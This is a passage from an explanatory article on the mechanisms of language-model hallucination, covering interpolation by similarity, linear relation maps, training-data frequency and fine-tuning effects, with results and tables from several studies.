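|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | not available |
| All lowered by 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | not available |
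| All halved | 60% | 37% | 3% | not available |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 70% | 26% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All lowered by 0.5 | 11% | 4% | under 0.1% | 84% |

With the added option to abstain, the same drop in similarity makes a model likely to abstain instead of guessing confidently. A language model can also produce "I don't know", but this helps only if some internal signal of ignorance keeps that reply's score from falling with the others.

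Results from experiments on real networks are mixed. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that predictions tend towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For the unknown novelist, that guess would be the mix of nationalities among all the novelists in the training data. A false answer would then reflect how common each nationality is overall more than the nationalities of the nearest novelists.

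In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random noise to a vision transformer and found that it still activated recognisable concepts. When they shuffled the words of ordinary text, more concepts became active in a small transformer language model, especially in its middle layers. These networks therefore still activate concepts when the input is unfamiliar, but their output isn't necessarily confident, since a network with many concepts active at once could still spread its probabilities widely.

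### How far a transformer resembles this predictor

A transformer contains the same formula in its attention layers. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, write the output of attention at position $t$ as

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{Z_t}\, v_s.$$

The network computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the representations at each position, and $Z_t$ makes the weights add up to one. The result is a similarity-weighted average, with $q_t \cdot k_s$ as the similarity and $\sqrt{d}$ as the temperature. It averages over the words in the current prompt, whereas the toy predictor averages over facts it learned earlier.

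The last step also resembles the toy because it compares the final vector with a vector for each token, but the items compared are tokens, not facts. The model stores what it learned about novelists in its parameters, some of it perhaps as linear relations, and has no list of neighbours to look up. The toy shows what prediction by similarity would do, but only experiments can show how closely a trained transformer behaves like it.

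An experiment by Marro and colleagues supports the argument's assumption of smoothness. They gave Llama 3 8B a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they gradually reduced the weight of those four words in the attention formula, the model's most probable answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1, and the probabilities changed continuously. Training text contains no words with reduced weight, yet the model gave sensible answers. However, the experiment varied only the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model is equally smooth between the facts it learned about different people.

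### Why a blend of texts looks normal

An image generator can output any value for a pixel, so a blend may produce something that doesn't exist, such as a sixth finger. A language model has to choose from a fixed list of tokens, so a vector midway between two words still gives probabilities over real words. A vector midway between two sentences can also lead to a normal sentence. *SMOTExT* (2025), a method for creating extra training data, deliberately averages the vectors of two texts and has a language model turn the result into a coherent text with features of both.

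Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give an example of a blend going wrong. A jester debates whether to bow first to the woman or the king, and GPT-2, an early language model, has to predict whom the jester chooses. It should favour "woman" and "king", so its final vector needs to be close to both. But the vectors for "woman", "king", "queen" and "man" roughly form a parallelogram, with "woman" and "king" at opposite corners. The midpoint between them is therefore also the midpoint between "queen" and "man". The scores obey the same rule:

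$$z_{\text{woman}} + z_{\text{king}} \approx z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}.$$

If this held exactly, "woman" and "king" could not both score higher than "queen" and "man". GPT-2 gave "king" a probability of 0.70, "queen" 0.15 and "woman" 0.05, although the story has no queen. When the researchers let the model use several final vectors instead of one, "woman" rose to 0.40 and "queen" fell to 0.01.

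The word "queen" is wrong only in this story, since the jester could well have bowed to a queen in another. False facts in text usually combine real things that don't belong together, such as a person and a date. The closest match among images is the picture with two squares, where each shape is fine but the combination is wrong. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure, in which image generators draw each letter correctly but combine the letters into nonsense. Readers can see at once that such a word is meaningless, but a wrong birthday looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

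A language model can also mix facts across several tokens. Suppose an unknown person has two main neighbours, born on 4 March and 21 May, with weights of 73% and 27%. If the model picks the day and the month independently, it will combine one neighbour's day with the other's month about 39% of the time, giving 4 May or 21 March. In practice the month depends on the day the model has just written, which may make both more likely to come from the same neighbour. Still, a test that checks only for whole birthdays copied from similar people would miss some of the answers that interpolation produces.

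## Why does a model have an answer ready about something that does not exist?

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented the name "Tedoso Hall" for *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. When they asked a language model which country the hall is in, it answered "United States". A model also placed Bolo-03459, a fictitious star, in the constellation Scorpius. No training text can have linked either name to an answer, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about other landmarks and stars.

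### How a model recalls a fact

Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should continue with "trumpet". In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward networks add attributes to the representation at the last token of the name, such as the instrument Davis played and the town where he was born. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) summarises earlier work on this step, according to which the attributes added depend mostly on the name and little on the text before it. Meanwhile, the relation ("plays the") reaches the last position in the text. Attention heads in later layers then pick out the attribute that fits the relation and move it to that position, where the model produces the next word.

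*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tested whether gathering attributes matters. Replacing the subject's representation with a version from an early layer made attention extract the correct attribute up to 50% less often. The later extraction by attention also matters, since the correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th among all tokens on average in the subject's representation, but first in what attention passed on.

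A model can fail either to gather a subject's attributes or to extract the answer from them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, gave three models about 80,000 fill-in questions and looked at the feed-forward outputs for each subject. If the correct answer did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they classed the error as a failure to gather attributes; otherwise they attributed it to the extraction step. Failures to gather accounted for 22% of errors in Llama-2, 30% in Pythia and 67% in GPT-J.

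When the model failed to gather a subject's attributes, the subject tended to be obscure and the wrong answer was often nonsensical. When it failed to extract the right attribute, the subject often had a stronger association with the wrong answer than with the right one. An invented name should be an extreme case of the first failure, since the model has no attributes to gather. But "United States" and "Scorpius" are at least the right type of answer, so something other than knowledge of the subject must supply the type.

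### Relations that one matrix can approximate

Between the subject's representation and the final one lie many layers of non-linear computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that for some relations a single matrix $W$ and a single offset $b$ come close to the result:

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

Here $s$ is the subject's representation in a middle layer and $o$ is the vector that the model decodes into the answer. The same $W$ and $b$ apply to every musician, including Miles Davis and Cat Stevens. To estimate them, the researchers measured how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, averaged this over eight examples and made the resulting slope somewhat steeper.

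The researchers tested the map on 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, it reproduced the answer in at most 6% of cases, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. The model must retrieve those names in some more complicated way.

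Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depend on the structure that the map describes. They used the map in reverse to calculate what change to Miles Davis's vector should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and made that change inside the network. For relations with a good map, these edits worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with a guitarist's.

In another experiment, they gave GPT-J prompts containing falsehoods, for instance stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model gave the true answer to only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The linear map, applied to the subject's vector, still recovered the true answer for 54% of them.

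A linear map has an output for any vector, whether or not the subject exists. Suppose one fits $W$ and $b$ to known pairs by least squares. The map then sends the average subject $\bar s$ to the average object $\bar o$, and

$$\hat o = \bar o + W(s - \bar s).$$

The output is always a weighted sum of the objects used in the fit, with weights that add up to one, though some may be negative. This is interpolation in the sense of prediction by similarity.

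Suppose there are only two countries, and one number in the landmark's vector is +1 for French landmarks and −1 for American ones. An invented hall might have −0.2, perhaps because of how its name is spelled. The map then returns a vector that is 60% "United States" and 40% "France", so the most probable answer is "United States", and nothing in the calculation marks the hall as unknown.

The example assumes that the output stays among the countries, and some evidence supports this. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Maps often worked for other relations, provided that the answers were the same kind of thing. For example, the country of a capital city and the country of a dish share a general "country of X" property. A map that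 extracts such a general property could plausibly return a country for an unfamiliar subject.

But maps do miss the right region. Rohweder and colleagues tested a map for capital cities on 22 countries whose capitals the model could give correctly, and the map returned the right capital for only 12. For Kazakhstan and Tanzania, the maps for capitals and largest cities could return the country's own name instead of a city. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, they could return Paris, a city with obvious associations with both countries. The maps did worse on countries that are rarer in text, so we can't assume they behave well on subjects that never occur in text.

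### Invented subjects in 15 relations

Lu and colleagues reasoned that if a linear relation makes a suitable answer easy to produce, models should hallucinate more about linear relations than about others. Their test, SyntHal, covers 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. A program assembled the subjects' names from lists of parts. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged 5 of the 3,000 prompts as possible matches with something real, all of them superheroes.

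The researchers told each model to answer with a short phrase. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each reply gave a specific answer or declined to. Specific answers counted as hallucinations. A manual check of 200 replies confirmed Gemini's verdict on each one. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that received a specific answer.

To measure linearity, they fitted a map for each relation on 75% of a set of real subject-object pairs and tried it on the rest. The score is

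$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \left[\cos(\hat o, o) - \cos(s, o)\right],$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It records how much closer the map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the true object. In their examples, the score is 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

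The hallucination rate rose with linearity in all four models.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | Rate with "single short phrase" | Rate with no instruction | Rate when invited to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

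The correlation was 0.81 for the base model of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation between relations that goes along with linearity, which ranges from about a third in the larger Mistral model to about 81% in the smaller one. Size alone doesn't remove the pattern, at least in these models, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

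The wording of the prompt affects how often a model hallucinates far more than linearity does. When the prompt invited models to say "I don't know", hallucination rates fell almost to zero, and Lu and colleagues could no longer measure a meaningful correlation between linearity and hallucination. The models may have some internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, or the instruction may have made them abstain on nearly everything. The researchers tried this prompt only on invented subjects, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a linear relation may make an answer available, but it doesn't force the model to give it.

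### Real subjects

When the same models were also asked about real people, places and things, 81% of their 13,960 wrong answers were the right type of thing for the question. For example, one model answered Nike when asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera part. The share of wrong answers of the right type rose with linearity in all four models, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82. This fits the idea that a linear map reaches the region of companies or countries even when it misses the correct one.

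However, the scoring may account for some of this. An answer counted as the right type only if it named something that exists. When a model made up "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the answer failed, although most readers would find it plausible. Guesses at a father's name are more likely to fail this way than guesses at a country, which nearly always name a real one. Relations between people also tend to have low linearity, so the scoring favours the linear relations.

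When the models answered a question instead of declining, they were also right more often if the relation was more linear. The interpolation argument predicts this combination, but a small number of possible answers would explain it more simply, because a guess would be both easier to make and more likely to be correct.

### Does linearity cause the hallucinations?

Lu and colleagues say that they have not shown this. Each correlation uses 15 points, one per relation. All the correlations stay above 0.5 when any single relation is left out, but the 95% interval for Gemma runs from 0.19 to 0.95. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, who made edits, Lu and colleagues also didn't intervene in the network. They never applied the map for countries to Tedoso Hall to see whether it returns "United States". If it returned "France", the map could hardly be the source of the model's answer.

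The most serious alternative explanation is the number of possible answers. A landmark can be on one of only seven continents, but nearly every person has a different father. To allow for this, Lu and colleagues calculated an effective number of answers for each relation. Ten equally common answers count as ten, but the effective number is lower if one answer is much more common than the rest.

This number and the choice of model together accounted for 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised that to 65%. The estimated effect of linearity barely shrank, but its p-value was 0.088, so it was no longer significant by the usual standard. Linearity stayed significant with five other ways of allowing for the spread of answers, but the data still can't rule out that models hallucinate about continents and constellations mainly because there are few to choose from.

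Linearity partly reflects the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 relations appeared together in training text. Edits through the linear map worked better for relations whose pairs appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The maps became nearly perfect once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and about 2,000 times for GPT-J.

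They left out the landmark-to-continent relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica, so a map could get those right by always giving that answer. SyntHal includes the relation, but removing it changes the correlations very little. Rohweder and colleagues found that common answers had a similar influence in a newer model, OLMo 3. How well the maps reproduced the model's answers correlated at 0.57 with how often the objects appeared in its training data, but at only 0.14 with how often the subjects did.

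### The pull of frequent associations

Perhaps frequency explains the errors without any need for similarity. Tedoso Hall has never appeared together with any country, so the frequency of the pair can't decide the answer, but how often each answer appears overall could. A model that had learned only that questions about a landmark's country often end in "United States" would give the same reply without comparing Tedoso Hall with anything.

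In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) propose that frequent associations pull the representation off course as it passes through the layers. At each layer, they convert the vector at the answer position into the words it best matches. They then replace individual words in the prompt to see which concepts each word supports.

One prompt used "bank" with "river" as the clue to its meaning. In a small Qwen model with about 28 layers, the best-matching words at layer 15 were still about rivers. By layers 23 and 27 they were mostly about money, and the model answered as if "bank" meant a financial institution.

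To measure this drift, the researchers sort the matching words into those that fit the context and those that fit the competing reading. Their score is the share of the total alignment that belongs to the first group. Across their test examples, lower scores at the last layer went with higher error rates (a correlation of −0.86).

That figure is less impressive than it looks because the score at the last layer uses the same word vectors from which the model calculates its output, so it comes close to measuring the wrong answer itself. The drift through the earlier layers is more informative. But Bhatia and colleagues didn't count how often the competing words appear together in training text, so frequency is only their interpretation of the drift. Their four models were also small, with between 135 million and a billion parameters.

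*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns the pull of frequency into a formula. Suppose a prompt activates a correct association and a misleading shortcut, which occurred in the training text with frequencies $\pi_\star$ and $\pi_s$. Under the paper's assumptions,

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_\star}.$$

If a shortcut association was ten times as common as the correct one, the wrong answer is at least about ten times as probable as the right one. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there too. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, so that only their frequencies matter.

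The experiments used 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists and one fact that ruled out one of them. With only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, both at their lower reasoning settings. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

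Many errors occurred even when the model could recall the relevant facts. The researchers asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low setting answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist. This resembles the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues found in much older models.

However, the simplest frequency explanation, that models just prefer famous names, failed. It predicts more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but every model made fewer, at every setting. For Claude at its low setting, the error rate was 17% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% otherwise. The paper concludes that the pull toward the wrong name must come from specific associations, such as a scientist with a prize or a university, but it did not measure how frequent those associations are.

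Similarity may also have contributed to the confusion in this experiment. The researchers converted the scientists' profiles to vectors and chose pairs that were close together. They had no comparison group of dissimilar pairs, so it is unclear how much of the confusion came from similarity and how much from frequency.

### Frequency and similarity in one predictor

The two explanations are easier to compare if one adds frequency to the simple predictor that weights known answers by similarity. Suppose the answer $i$ occurred $n_i$ times in training. If every occurrence counts, its weight becomes

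$$w_i = \frac{n_i\, e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j n_j\, e^{s_j/T}}.$$

The weights depend only on frequency when all the similarities $s_i$ are equal, and only on similarity when all the answers are equally frequent. Otherwise, a distant neighbour can outweigh a close one if it is much more frequent. In the earlier example of the unknown novelist with French, Belgian and Chilean neighbours, "Chilean" had a weight of only 0.2%. If the training text mentions the Chilean novelist a thousand times as often as each of the others, that weight rises to 64%.

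An example from Bhatia and colleagues seems to involve both fame and similarity. A prompt described the entrepreneur Elon Ganor, but the model gave a far higher probability to Elon Musk. Musk's fame may well have decided the outcome, but many technology founders are famous. The shared first name and a description that fits both men would explain why the model favored Musk over other famous founders.

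In other cases, frequency alone gives the wrong prediction. Rohweder and colleagues used a relation-neutral prompt, "is known for", to read out what OLMo 3 associates with various names. For Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset lists as an actor, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblowing". Actors are rarely known for whistleblowing, but a law firm called Thommessen is, so the association must have come from a neighbour with the same name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five results included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. These were associations in the model's representations, not answers to factual questions, but they are what we would expect if obscure names take on the attributes of better-known ones.

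Varying the name could distinguish between the two explanations for Tedoso Hall. If a model places invented landmarks with Japanese-sounding names in Japan and those with Polish-sounding names in Poland, it must be using the names' similarity to real ones. If it places them all in the United States, the frequency of that answer is enough to explain the result.

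## Do correct inferences and invented facts come from the same learning?

Suppose a model learns in training that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul also lives in Paris. When a user asks what Raul speaks, the model sensibly answers "French". Now suppose the training text had said that Alice codes in Java instead of saying that she speaks French. If the model then answers that Raul codes in Java, it has invented a fact by the same step. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that both answers come from a single ability, out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing implications from facts that were learned in training and are not in the prompt.

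The interpolation argument predicts that the same mechanism produces correct inferences and invented facts, since Raul resembles Alice equally in both cases. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of texts. Because they choose the new facts, they know which facts about Raul were in those texts and which the model had to infer.

### Fictitious people with arbitrary traits

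Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on sentences about 100 people with made-up names. Each person had one of five facts, each paired with an implication. For example, Daniel Gray was born in Brazil, which implied that he codes in Assembly. The training data contained the facts for all 100 people but the implications for only 20 of them, four per fact. The researchers then tested whether the models could predict the implications for the other 80.

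One set of pairs was correct, linking Paris with French and Tokyo with Japanese. The other four were arbitrary. One gave each city the wrong language, and the rest linked countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with kinds of music.

| Mean rank (0 is best) | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
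|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, the five facts and the five implications. A rank of 0 means the model gave that answer the highest probability. Random ranking would average 4.5. A model that had learned only that "codes in" takes a programming language, without linking the languages to countries, would average 2. Of the twenty scores for arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2, though a few only slightly. Four examples were therefore usually enough for a model to learn a meaningless association and apply it to new people.

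These scores are somewhat flattering because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates (the size of the training steps) for each model and set of pairs, and reported the one with the best result on the missing implications. The table therefore shows what the models can learn under favourable settings, which may differ from what they usually learn.

All five models did best on the true pairs. The researchers attribute this to the pairs agreeing with what the models had learned before fine-tuning. A model that already links Paris with French could answer the question about Raul without any of the four examples. The arbitrary pairs are therefore better evidence of what fine-tuning taught.

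The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA, a set of factual questions. They paired ten birthplaces at random with ten sports and gave the sport for half the people. The mean ranks ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, while a random order of the ten sports would give at least 4.5.

If all four known examples of people born in Brazil code in Assembly, "Assembly" is arguably a reasonable guess for someone else born there. It is still a hallucination under the broad definition, because no training text supports it for that person. The two kinds of inference are hard to separate because nothing in the fine-tuning data indicates that living in Paris affects which language people speak but not which programming language they use, so a model can only get that from elsewhere.

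### Why a network fills in the blank

In an attention layer, the value matrix $W_V$ extracts something from the vector at one position, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns it into an update at another. Theorists often replace these matrices with their product, $W = W_O W_V^\top$, because the layer can still represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues found that this simplification changes what the layer learns.

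They trained two very small transformers, one with separate matrices and one with a combined matrix, on a symbolic version of the task. Each had a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. The task had 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and implications, and the training data gave the implication for one person in four. Both transformers fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices also predicted the missing implications.

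The explanation lies in gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards one with small parameters. For a single matrix, "small" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. For two matrices, gradient descent tends towards a small sum of squared entries across both, which amounts to a small nuclear norm for their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in each of its independent directions.

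A small example shows the difference. Let the columns of a matrix stand for Alice and Raul and its rows for Paris and French:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The training data fix three entries, because Alice and Raul both live in Paris and Alice speaks French. They say nothing about $x$, which links Raul to French. The two norms are

$$\lVert M\rVert_F = \sqrt{3 + x^2}, \qquad \lVert M\rVert_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|x-1|}.$$

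The Frobenius norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where it is 1.73, compared with 2 at $x = 1$. A network that minimises it leaves the entry blank. The nuclear norm is 2.24 at $x = 0$ but falls to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so a network that minimises it fills the entry in.

With $x = 1$, Alice and Raul can share a vector, so one direction in the network's representation space is enough to link both people to both answers. With $x = 0$, the network needs a second direction to tell them apart. This is interpolation in the sense of prediction by similarity, but the similarity comes from a fact the two people share, whereas Tedoso Hall could resemble other landmarks only through its name. The arithmetic would be the same if the second row stood for Java instead of French.

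The theorem is weaker than the example suggests. It assumes fixed attention weights and small enough training steps. If the direction of the two matrices' parameters settles, that direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of the nuclear norm, subject to every correct answer in the training data scoring at least 1 higher than every wrong one. A point can meet these conditions without being the minimum. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training reaches the minimum under mild assumptions. For the combined matrix, they prove that the direction is a global minimum of the Frobenius norm.

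They then work out what happens at each minimum. Suppose that $m_{\text{train}}$ of the people with a given fact have their implication in the training data and $m_{\text{test}}$ do not. Under some regularity conditions, the separate matrices score the correct missing implication higher than any other answer by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right\}.$$

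In the experiment with the five language models, these numbers were 4 and 16, which would give a margin of 0.5, half the margin that the training examples require. Even one example makes the margin positive. But for the combined matrix, the margin over other implications is exactly zero, no matter how many examples there are.

Standard transformers keep the two matrices separate, so the theory places them among the models that fill in blanks. But the theory leaves out their many layers and their feed-forward networks, which handle much of the recall of facts. There may be other mechanisms too. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many published examples, fine-tuning essentially adds one constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept. A constant vector is unlikely to link five countries with five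 different programming languages, so it probably doesn't explain the results of Huang and colleagues.

### From Indianapolis to India

A model's existing knowledge also determines what it infers from a new fact. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied Llama 3 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", and put 10,000 different words in place of X. For each word, they recorded the scores that the model gave to roughly a hundred cities after one prompt and to roughly a hundred countries after the other. A single matrix and offset approximately turned the city scores into the country scores:

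$$z_{\text{country}}(X) \approx W z_{\text{city}}(X) + b.$$

This map connects the answers to two questions about the same subject, whereas the linear relations tested in SyntHal connect a subject's vector to its answer. Peng and colleagues fitted the map on half of the words and tested it on the other half. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.89 for city and country, but only 0.55 for chief executive and company.

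Each entry of $W$ shows how strongly one city's score goes with one country's. Shanghai's strongest link is to China. Indianapolis's strongest link is to India, followed by Indonesia, and the United States isn't among its top five. Overall, 42% of cities have their strongest link to their own country.

These links affect what happens when the model learns something new. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on statements about where X lives, it predicted the correct country for X in 54% of cases, compared with less than 1% for random guesses. But when it learned that X lives in Indianapolis, it predicted India. The weight in $W$ from Indianapolis to India was 0.15, and the weight to the United States was −0.05.

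Some errors depended on how probable each country was to begin with. Helsinki had a strong link to Finland, but the model answered Sweden, which had a much higher initial probability. The same effect could correct a bad link. Karnataka, a state in India, was most strongly linked to Rwanda, yet the model answered India because it is so common. This is consistent with similarity and frequency jointly determining the answer.

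In arithmetic, the scores for numbers after "X+1=" and "X+2=" were strongly correlated (0.93), because the same number tended to score highly after both. A model that learned "X+1=5" therefore raised the probability of 5, not 6, as the answer to "X+2=". None of the inferences from one sum to the other was correct.

Peng and colleagues attribute the links largely to the representations of individual words. To test this, they replaced all the layers between Llama's input and output word vectors with a simple average followed by one small network. They trained it on 1,024 pairs of sentences about cities and countries, then taught it new people's cities. It predicted the right country 98% of the time. When they shuffled the pairs so that Shanghai went with Japan and Tokyo with France, accuracy fell to 23%. The word vectors for Shanghai and China evidently already contained something that made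 the true pairing easier to learn. But those vectors come from text in which the two words often occur together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of co-occurrence.

### When new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model wrong about things it used to get right. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data. The models learned these facts more slowly than familiar ones, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

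Later experiments found that the effect of new training examples depends on which facts they resemble. This would not be expected if models were only imitating a habit of answering, which is a different explanation from interpolation. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one odd text at a time, including one that associates joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also described sand and human skin as vermilion. The spillover was much weaker for prompts about other topics, such as jobs or countries. It was strongest when the new word had been very improbable in its context before training, with a probability below about one in a thousand.

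In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of resemblance. They taught Qwen 2.5, at 1.5 billion parameters, the countries of invented places. Some names were made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places it had known before fell 39 percentage points from its peak when the new names looked real, but no more than 4 points when they were random identifiers.

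They also tried names between these extremes, replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the names' representations were to those of real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each type.

| Invented names | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
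| Two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is stronger evidence for interpolation than the correlations in SyntHal. Kaplan and colleagues controlled the names, measured nearness inside the network before training, and found that it predicted the order of the losses. If the cause were a habit of answering or a shortage of memory, the damage would have been similar in all four cases.

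Their theory treats the model's knowledge as a store that pairs a vector $k$ for each place with an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, a training step changes the score of Greece for Milan by an amount

$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) \propto k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}.$$

If enough such changes add up, Greece can overtake Italy. The accuracy figures show how many answers the model lost, but not whether each wrong answer came from the nearest invented places.

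Similarity in form may matter more than similarity in meaning. Indianapolis and India, for example, share their opening letters and little else. Dang and colleagues taught models reasoning tasks about people who were not in their earlier training data, then tested variants of those tasks on people who were. Accuracy fell by 16.6% when a variant had similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% when it had the same meaning but different wording. They compared whole questions, while Kaplan and colleagues compared names, but both found more spillover between items that looked alike.

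### Removing false inferences and keeping true ones

Researchers have reduced this damage in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the probabilities it gave early in fine-tuning. The loss of accuracy on known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Sun and colleagues cut the unwanted spillover by 50 to 95% with two methods, one that altered the training text and one that discarded the largest parameter changes. Dang and colleagues added known facts at the end of fine-tuning. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

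These results show that a model can learn a new fact without corrupting old ones, but not that it can still draw the right conclusions from the new fact. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately used facts from which little else follows. If their penalty also stopped a model from inferring that Raul speaks French, their test would not detect it. The decisive experiment would apply these methods to the tasks of Huang and colleagues and check whether the model stops inventing "Java" but still infers "French".

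The theory suggests that changing the network won't be enough, because the combined matrix removes the true inference along with the false one. Better data could separate the two. Real text mentions many Parisians who program in other languages, and each is evidence against a link between Paris and Java, while most text about Parisians supports the link with French. Peng and colleagues found that larger Llama models linked cities to the correct countries more often, so at least some false links become rarer without any change in the mechanism.

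Data can't prevent false inferences from a pattern that is usually right. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictitious people whose surnames were linked to attributes such as their birthplace. At a link strength of 0.9, the surname gives the right birthplace for at least nine out of ten people. A model that infers an unfamiliar person's birthplace from their surname is usually correct, but it makes the same inference about the exceptions. Unless something else marks out the exceptions, the model can avoid those errors only by giving up the correct guesses too. Teaching the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people worked less well as the link grew stronger, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better. The researchers also prove that a simplified kind of predictor must rely on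 such correlations to generalise well.

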